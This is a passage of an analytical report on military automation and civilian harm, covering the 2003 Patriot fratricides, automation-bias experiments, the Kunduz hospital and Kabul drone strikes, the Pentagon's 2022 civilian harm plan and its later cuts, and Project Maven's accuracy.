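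US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The board's account is more useful for planning, because transponders will keep failing and the other seven factors determined whether a failure would be fatal.

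After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check. Hawley recounts that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare for a shot but had forgotten or did not know that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as it had a ready launcher. An interceptor hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot.

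Accounts differ on what the system had detected. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the air defence headquarters made the same mistake. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile and locked on to the jet. If he is right, the crew may never have considered that an aircraft was involved, and even a perfect transponder reply from the F/A-18 might not have changed their minds.

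The standby order was reasonable, but it failed because its safety depended on a setting the director did not have in mind. A fallback procedure needs testing with the system in the mode crews will use, and with orders given in the ordinary words people will use.

### Trust in the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft bring the total to eleven engagements, so roughly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. Some accounts put the rate at 25 per cent because they also count an incident on 25 March, when an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

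The panel found three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information as well as people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but not the war that took place. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

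The panel compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. If a system detects all nine missiles and mistakes an aircraft for a missile on only one flight in a thousand, it will produce about 41 false alarms, and more than four in five of its missile warnings will be wrong. An operator who has heard that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate may not realise this. The same problem arises when AI searches a city for a few military sites among many thousands of ordinary buildings.

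Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where speed mattered more than the occasional mistake. The Patriot worked in lower, crowded airspace, and its rules handled ambiguous objects badly. In early studies, Hawley and others argued against using automatic mode on aircraft, and in its first guidance, in 1984, the Army told units not to use it.

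In the 1991 war, Scuds came too fast for operators to direct each step of an engagement, so crews switched the Patriot to automatic. Hawley believed this experience left the Army complacent about the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the danger but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then assigned less experienced crews to the Patriot and trained them less. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

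Hawley has a personal stake, since the accidents proved him right. But the British board also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The Defense Science Board's finding on trust supports the same conclusion.

They differ more on the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. Hawley doubts that this can work without much more training, because people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and intervening when it is wrong. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley says training did not get much longer. After the F/A-18 was lost, the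 Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew the units' authority to fire on their own, and it still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure automation bias by comparing people's decisions with and without a computer's advice. An accident report doesn't allow that comparison, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The samples represented all adults in seven of the countries and urban adults in China and Russia.

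Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten scored rounds, with part of the picture hidden and seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, the person usually received advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the person could then keep or change the answer.

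People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Expertise was rare in the sample, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the quiz questions about AI correctly. The results suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make some military users more trusting before it makes them more careful.

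Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves, and only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer:

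| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all these cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. This is a sensible way to treat advice, but members of the public in the comparison group did not treat it this way.

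It is less clear how much of the gap training explains. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52 per cent, close to what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after AI chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. They say they cannot prove that the training was responsible. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

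Both the cadets and the public were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and the cadets did no better. Training a force only to doubt AI may therefore solve just half of the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the Fogarty report shows that it had not.

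The experiment also differed from a Patriot control station in ways that probably made bias less likely. Participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's label first, had no picture of the aircraft, and believed that a missile was about to hit them. The study also did not test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has watched the Patriot stop missile after missile is therefore more at risk than the participants, who received wrong advice at random.

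### Whether the way the Army bought the software was to blame

Hawley mainly criticizes how the Army used the Patriot after it entered service. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organizations both concentrate on systems already in service, and so miss the earlier years when officials and contractors make most of the decisions that affect safety.

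Armed forces have usually bought software through the waterfall model. Officials and contractors write the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, leave known hazards in place, and hide other hazards that designers would have found if they had known how soldiers would use the system. As an example of a bad display, he quotes Hawley, who recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money.

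His best evidence that users were ignored comes from the Vincennes. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, pressed the maker of Aegis to add a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, and Admiral Crowe suggested such a display after the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

Dhahran fits part of Ding's theory well. The project office did not know that crews were leaving their systems on for days, and closer contact with them would have corrected that. But the office changed the software six times during the conflict and released the clock correction five days after receiving the Israeli data, which was faster and more flexible than Ding's model predicts. Ding says that the Army did not make the fix a priority, whereas GAO attributes the delay in delivery to wartime transport. His claim that a better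 organizational culture could not have prevented the failure is hard to accept, because the Army could have used data recorders, calculated the 20-hour limit and put it in the warning without changing the design. High-reliability researchers recommend habits of this kind.

Ding's case is stronger for the 2003 shootdowns. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Pilots knew how often Patriot radars locked on to them. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to intervene, and more training could not have added any. Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory better, because Patriot radars operating close together had interacted to create a false track that designers would have struggled to foresee.

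Yet involving users sooner might not have helped, because the Army had early advice against automatic mode and overruled it after 1991. Other causes, such as the Tornado's transponder, the missing communications equipment and the order to ready the launchers, had little to do with how Raytheon, the main contractor, wrote the Patriot's software.

The theory therefore works better as an addition to the other two than as a replacement, and Ding partly presents it that way, as an explanation of why crews receive systems that are hard to operate safely. His cases cannot support much more than that. Most American military software of the period was developed through a waterfall process, so the use of that process in three systems that had accidents does not show that it caused them. For contrast, Ding cites a US Air Force planning tool developed with constant feedback from its users. Its programmers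 fixed an outage within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, but that was one mission, and a failure would have diverted aircraft rather than shot them down. Ding expects better evidence as the US military moves large combat systems, including Aegis, to continuous software development, which would let researchers compare accident records over years of use.

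## The Kunduz and Kabul strikes and the civilian harm plan that followed

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, and in August 2021 an American drone killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul. Neither strike had a central fault like the rounding error and the warning without a number that investigators found behind the Patriot failure at Dhahran. People chose both targets, and nothing in the public record suggests that AI identified them, but a force using AI would still depend on the checks that failed. *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025) names these as the two strikes that drew heavy media scrutiny before the Pentagon adopted its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm.

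### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan, on 28 September 2015, and American special forces were soon helping Afghan troops retake it. In the early hours of 3 October, an AC-130U, a large gunship that circles its target and fires from one side, attacked a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, and wounded dozens more, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016).

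U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) contains the findings of the military inquiry led by Major General William Hickman. He and two other generals came from outside Afghanistan to make the inquiry more objective, though the US military was again investigating itself.

Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a Taliban-occupied building, and the American team on the ground supported the request. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), a news account of the findings, the gunship took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and its crew had not prepared adequately. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the crew had left without the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital. On the way, a communications system failed,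 so the crew could no longer exchange updates with several headquarters.

The Afghans supplied the correct coordinates, which reached the crew through a special forces commander and a controller who directs air strikes from the ground. Texas Public Radio (2016) quotes the official account of what followed. The aircraft was so far from the site that the crew could not find the building, and when they entered the coordinates, the aircraft's system pointed to an open field. They then searched by eye for a building that fitted the Afghans' description and settled on the hospital. The intended target was 440 yards (about 400 metres) from the hospital, according to KPBS (2016).

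Campbell added that when the aircraft moved closer, its system pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the one they had matched to the description. As on the Vincennes, the crew held to a mistaken identification even though their equipment was correct. This crew had some excuse, because the same system had just directed them to an empty field and they could not easily tell that it had become reliable again.

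The hospital was on the American no-strike list, which should have stopped the attack even then. According to Campbell, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base shortly before firing. Staff there had the list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it, and because of the earlier failure they had no video from the aircraft. Software can make that comparison instantly. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool Palantir has since demonstrated that searches for protected sites within a chosen distance of a proposed target. But the coordinates in the original request were correct, and a search within 400 yards of them would have found no hospital. The tool would have caught the error only if somebody had run it again on the building the crew was aiming at.

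Only MSF knew for certain that the building was a hospital, and it had no direct way to interrupt the attack. Its staff telephoned American officials, and Dawn (2016) reports that word finally reached the crew. By Campbell's timeline, the call came at 02:20, twelve minutes after the firing began. Headquarters did not understand the mistake until 02:37, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

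Two faults damaged four nominally separate safeguards. The early departure weakened the crew's preparation and left them without the no-strike data, and the communications fault cut off both the crew's updates and the video to headquarters.

The investigators concluded that the strike was not a war crime because the crew did not know they were firing on a medical facility, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016). Sixteen people reportedly faced discipline, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, ordered steps to prevent a recurrence. A finding about intent helps to decide whether anyone committed a crime, but it does not prevent similar strikes. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt (2022) discusses, argues that armed forces tend to attribute such deaths to individual failings. She thinks they mislabel many deaths as accidents when the causes lie in standing rules, procedures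 and training, which commanders could change.

### The white car in Kabul

Haste explains much of what went wrong at Kunduz, but the analysts in Kabul had about eight hours to watch their target. On 29 August 2021 American forces were finishing their evacuation from Kabul's airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. Analysts followed one such car by drone. It stopped at a building that they linked to the local branch of Islamic State, and later they saw men load the car with containers that they took for explosives.

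The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity. He was giving colleagues lifts and running errands, and the containers held water. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, partly because a second explosion seemed to show the car had held a bomb. It acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, after journalists identified Ahmadi and retraced his day.

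The analysts had collected a lot of evidence, but most of it fit an aid worker almost as well as a bomber. Suppose, with invented figures, that one white Corolla in a thousand belonged to an attacker, and that an attacker would make a given stop or pick up a given load 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an ordinary driver. Each observation multiplies the odds that the driver is an attacker by 90/80, or 1.125. Ten independent observations multiply them by about 3.2, which raises the chance from one in a thousand to roughly one in 300. After watching the car for eight hours, someone who already believed it carried a bomb would be likely to feel far more certain than that.

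Crootof sees confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief, in both Afghan strikes. AI could combine it with automation bias. If software flags a car as suspicious, analysts who trust the flag may interpret the rest of the day's video to fit it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no breach of the law of war. He called the strike an honest mistake and attributed it to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but he thought people watching in real time could easily have missed it.

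Said proposed that strike teams adopt procedures against confirmation bias, including a red team whose job is to challenge the identification of the target. He also proposed that everyone involved in a strike share more information about the operation, and that commands review how they check for civilians before firing.

The analysts had the slack that Perrow considered valuable, but it did little good, apparently because nobody was assigned to look for an innocent explanation. A red team has that task, but it may make the same mistake if it sees only the same video. In this case, a useful challenger would have asked who else visited the building and whether any aid group had a white Corolla on the road.

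### Lewis's analysis of 2,000 incidents

Two strikes are too few to show whether such errors are rare. Larry Lewis told PBS that he disagreed with generals who concluded that no systemic problem caused civilian casualties, because the same patterns kept recurring. His evidence comes from years of work at CNA, the research organization that grew out of the Center for Naval Analyses.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) explain in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that the method began as a way to study friendly fire. CNA analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, combat-system data and news reports, then compared many reconstructions to find recurring causes. In one case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit both civilians and friendly troops. The analysts called this error misassociation, and the case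 led them to study civilian harm the same way.

The research began with Iraqi checkpoints and convoys, where soldiers were shooting at drivers who seemed threatening. In Afghanistan, US and international forces started tracking civilian harm in late 2008, at first to answer outside allegations. From 2009, CNA looked for patterns in these records, along with information from journalists and civil society groups. Later studies added Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski put the total at about 2,000 incidents, though elsewhere in the same report they refer to several thousand.

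Their explanation of how civilians come to harm separates misidentification from collateral damage. Counting each variant that they describe gives twelve pathways:

| Main cause | Pathway |
|---|---|
| Misidentification | Civilians look like fighters |
| Misidentification | Civilians behave in a way that seems threatening |
| Misidentification | Other information makes civilians seem to be a threat |
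| Misidentification | Someone attaches information about a real target to civilians (misassociation) |
| Collateral damage | The commander expects the harm and weighs it against the military gain |
| Collateral damage | In a planned strike, the damage estimate misses civilians who are already there |
| Collateral damage | In a planned strike, civilians arrive unseen after the estimate |
| Collateral damage | In a dynamic strike, the faster process misses civilians |
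| Collateral damage | Civilians enter the area at about the moment of the attack |
| Collateral damage | The weapon misses the target and hits civilians |
| Collateral damage | The weapon hits the target but also affects places nearby |
| Collateral damage | The strike sets off a further explosion |

The Kunduz strike was a misassociation because the crew attached the description of one building to another. The Kabul strike probably involved both a misassociation, linking the warning about a Corolla to Ahmadi's car, and a misreading of his behaviour. In June 2015, the Dutch struck a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, which they had correctly identified as a military target, but the secondary explosion of the explosives inside killed at least 70 civilians, according to Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues.

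Lewis and Ilachinski found that in about half of the civilian casualty incidents involving American forces in Afghanistan, the supposed target was civilian. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. An earlier CNA report gives a similar share, but of casualties instead of incidents, so the figure is best treated as approximate. That report's examples include girls cutting grass with sickles, whom soldiers mistook for men with weapons.

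The difference matters because the usual precautions against collateral damage do little against misidentification. A smaller bomb spares the neighbours but still kills civilians who have been mistaken for the target. Collateral damage estimates also depend on the target being identified correctly, so using AI to improve them would not address misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski believe this is why earlier American measures failed and the number of incidents kept rising from 2006 to 2008.

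Once analysts knew the cause, some remedies were simple. At checkpoints, soldiers warned drivers with green lasers, which some drivers read as a signal to go. Signs, rumble strips and notices to local people gave clearer warnings. Other plausible remedies caused harm. Commanders banned warning shots after a few had hurt civilians, but total harm rose because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

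In air strikes, by contrast, crews took more care with houses, as commanders had told them to, but went on striking groups of people in the open. Some crews also opened fire to defend troops under attack and kept firing after the danger had passed. New guidance addressed both habits. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year of the first changes in Afghanistan and then continued to fall. In January 2011 CNA's monthly figures showed the trend worsening again for several types of operation. Headquarters responded quickly, and the figures improved.

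CNA tracked both the number of incidents that harmed civilians and the share of strikes that did. A force using AI would also need both figures. If software doubled the number of strikes and cut the share that harmed civilians by a quarter, the number of harmful strikes would still rise by half.

### Whether protecting civilians costs missions

Crootof cites research which found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, although commanders have often assumed that care for civilians makes operations less effective. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues similarly describe the American measures in Afghanistan and Iraq as a "win–win", with no apparent harm to missions and no rise in friendly casualties. Avoiding misidentification helps the mission as well as civilians, because a crew that hits the wrong car wastes a missile and leaves the real attacker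 free.

Less civilian harm does not always accompany greater mission success. Another CNA study compared the two for American operations against senior terrorist leaders. The link held in Yemen from 2012 to 2014, when fewer missions succeeded and a larger share harmed civilians. But in Pakistan in 2014, the rate of civilian harm and mission success both fell. Even where both improve, good intelligence could explain both, so the figures do not prove that greater care made missions succeed.

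Some restrictions have clear military drawbacks. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict approval rules made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He also recalled hearing in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. His examples concern rules that required a very senior officer's consent or complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. They are weaker evidence against using a red team or taking a second look at a car, which need not take weeks.

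The incident data are also seriously limited because they include only the harm that someone noticed. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010, in which assessments based on aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. Misidentification may be especially easy to miss, because the dead can stay in the records as enemy fighters until someone visits the site. The true share of incidents involving misidentification could therefore be above half, though video also misses bystanders under rubble.

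Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge that the tracking was imperfect and that the rate depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. The 20 per cent fall has no comparison group, and it was reported by analysts who had recommended the changes. Most of the cases come from wars against insurgents who wore no uniforms. Lewis's finding that misidentification was behind half the cases in Afghanistan gives planners good reason to treat it as a major danger, but it is weak evidence of how often AI-supported targeting would go wrong in a different war.

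### The 2022 action plan

Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a plan in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. The DoD Inspector General (2026) traces some of the work to an earlier law that required a senior official to take charge of policy on civilian casualties, and to an order to draft that policy in January 2020, during the first Trump administration. The plan also drew on nine studies that had appeared since 2013 and took up 61 of their 68 recommendations.

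The plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. A committee of senior officials would direct the work. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, would train staff, advise commands and preserve the lessons of past incidents. By Crootof's count, the Pentagon hired about 166 people across the department. The Army began building a data platform to store reports of civilian harm in a standard form. In December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17, which requires commands to have a process for putting lessons into practice.

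Several measures addressed the errors seen at Kunduz and Kabul. The Army reopened a school for red teams, which ran its first course in the autumn of 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command required training on cognitive bias before deployment. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardize the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty, though the inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work met this aim. Standard terms would also be useful for AI, because an analyst's "likely" and a model's 90 per cent may appear in the same target folder, and a commander needs to know how they compare.

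The plan already had some problems before it was cut. At least 14 parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and it tracked progress through a system that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Only three of the ten combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, gave evidence that their operational plans even partly addressed the civilian environment. The department had also rejected a GAO recommendation to measure the plan's effect. It could count finished actions, but it had no agreed way to show that fewer civilians were dying.

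Deptula doubts such a system would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. Many would be military sites far from civilians, and planners would have no time for the checks they made in Afghanistan. An anonymous defence official replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine that greater speed puts civilians at higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas.

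The number of targets also counts against Deptula's conclusion, because at that pace even a low error rate would produce many wrong strikes every day. Headquarters would have little time to study them before the next day's list, so most of the learning would have to happen beforehand. For large wars, Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues recommend that armed forces rehearse and test alternatives in advance. The Pentagon had asked CNA how to prepare, and *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) was the answer.

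### The cuts since 2025

Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 and soon asked top US commanders whether to cut the programme. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), senior officers advised him to keep it. In February the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing or greatly reducing the Center of Excellence. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center.

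The inspector general found that Hegseth had still not announced a decision on these proposals by April 2026, but much of the department had acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting after December 2024. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the data platform, which had passed three of its five development milestones and was due to go into use on 1 October 2025.

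The plan missed its deadline. In February 2025 the inspector general judged seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete and four partly complete, although an appendix to the same report lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. None was fully complete by the end of September, and the inspector general now rated all of them at risk.

The loss of the platform made the duty to learn particularly hard to fulfill, because the platform was meant to support three of the center's nine legal purposes. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the commander overseeing the American war in Iran had dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Investigators could have used a database to record and compare the reports, though they would still have had to settle the cases themselves.

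In his reply to the inspector general, the under secretary for policy argued that the department complied with the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He said that the center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that a review of the policy would finish by the end of 2026. The vice director of the Joint Staff replied that his staff already shared lessons with the center and could not speed up the process without lowering its quality.

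These replies meet only part of the law. The law also requires the senior official to oversee compliance with the policy, and it gives the center specific tasks that a small staff may be unable to do without the planned tools. The inspector general therefore concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader at a hearing that it was breaking the law, according to Army Times (2026).

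Joint Staff and command officials also disagreed with the cuts. They told the inspector general that losing the staff and money would raise the risk of civilian deaths, failed strikes and damaged alliances, and that misidentified targets waste munitions and take people away from their normal duties. Their argument is close to Crootof's and does not depend on a humanitarian motive.

A former head of harm assessments at the center told The Intercept that the inspector general's review was a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Just Security notes that the previous inspector general's dismissal and his successor's ties to the administration had raised doubts about the office's independence, but also that many of the review's findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. If the office did lean towards the administration, its criticisms of the cuts are more credible.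 The former official's complaint is harder to check, because the inspector general did most of the review before October 2025 and its report gives no full count of the people who left.

In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties (The Intercept, 2026). Defense One reported in August that American forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. The United States was also fighting more intensively, so the deaths alone do not show what the cuts caused. Investigators would have to examine individual strikes to find out, and the Pentagon has lost many of the people it hired for that work.

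## Project Maven's early use and the claim that AI reduces error

Supporters of military AI hope that software can catch mistakes like those at Kunduz and in Kabul. One supporter was Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor wanted to reduce the errors in which American forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. He also pushed the military to use barely tested software in real wars, because he thought that only through use would AI improve and troops learn to trust it. Much of the evidence on whether Maven prevents errors therefore has to come from strikes, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

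### From drone footage to a targeting map

When Maven began in 2017, American drones were filming more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in one case, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven's team turned to computer vision, in which a program learns from thousands of labelled pictures to find similar objects in new ones. The program marks a spot in a video frame and attaches a label such as "vehicle" or "person". The label does not indicate who is in the vehicle or why they are driving.

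According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Sorting old footage fits that advice, since mislabelling a lorry wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. But Manson reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use the software for targeting, where the same mistake could get people killed.

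Google, the first main contractor, did not renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. Cukor then took his next idea to Palantir, a single digital map on which a user could click a white dot to get its coordinates for an attack. This became the Maven Smart System. By March 2026 it combined about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals, and every US combatant command had it. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a map with possible targets outlined in yellow and with friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones outlined in blue. Large language models now speed up the work around each target, as they did in the 2026 war with Iran, but they do not find the objects in the images.

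*AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers checked the pictures and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The image recognition and the map can fail separately. A detection model can miss a tank or mistake a bus for one. The map can show a correctly labelled lorry beside an intercepted call about a different lorry. It will also show a clinic without a blue outline if the clinic is missing from the no-strike data.

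### Using AI to warn of civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four uses of AI to protect civilians, based on their study of about 2,000 incidents. In one, software monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew when someone new enters, because crews tend to fixate on the target. Such an alert might have drawn attention to the child in the Kabul video. Software could also compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with the latest ones and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a building.

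The other two uses address misidentification. A tracking program could warn the crew when a civilian car has taken the place of the vehicle they were following on the screen. Another program could look for a red cross or red crescent and alert the crew or its commanders. Australian forces have tried this in field experiments, and Lewis and Ilachinski say the experiments showed that it was useful. The alert would only prompt a second look, since an enemy can misuse the symbol and a site can lose its protection.

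The best argument for tools that warn of civilians is that a false alarm usually causes only a delay, whereas a false alarm from a program that finds targets can lead to a death. Too many false warnings are still dangerous, because people start to ignore them. Devitt recounts that Uber reduced the sensitivity of its self-driving test cars because frequent alerts distracted the drivers, and one of the cars later killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Crews might also treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are present.

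Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary when Maven began, has used the record of misidentification in Afghanistan to argue for AI. He reasons that if people there so often mistook civilians for fighters, software that identified targets more reliably could save many lives. CNA's finding that misidentification lay behind about half of the incidents supports his premise. But his conclusion holds only if the software does better than people under the same conditions and the mistakes are of a kind that better recognition would fix. Some were of that kind, as when soldiers mistook girls' sickles for weapons. The analysts in Kabul, however, correctly saw a white Corolla and men loading containers. They were wrong about who the men were and what the containers held, and a more accurate vehicle detector would not have corrected them.

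The Pentagon did not build Maven mainly as a safeguard. According to Bateman and Manson, Work wanted automation so that American forces could act faster than an opponent could think. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries seeking equipment to protect civilians. Devitt explains that such priorities can affect the software. If engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, the software will be worse at finding what crews should avoid. Maven's record at finding targets is weak evidence of how well the four protective tools would work, because nobody has used them on a comparable scale.

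### How accurate Maven was

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere.

A single percentage does not show whether the software missed real tanks or labelled other things as tanks. A missed tank is a lost opportunity for the attacker, but a bus labelled as a tank can lead to civilian deaths. The comparison also does not measure how well people do with Maven's help. If all the errors were missed objects, and the software missed 40 per cent and people 16 per cent independently, the two searching separately would together miss only about 6 per cent (0.40 × 0.16). This is a good reason to use a detector that is worse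 than a person, as long as the person searches too. But the combined list would include any false alarms from both, and an analyst who looks only at what the software flags will not find the objects it missed.

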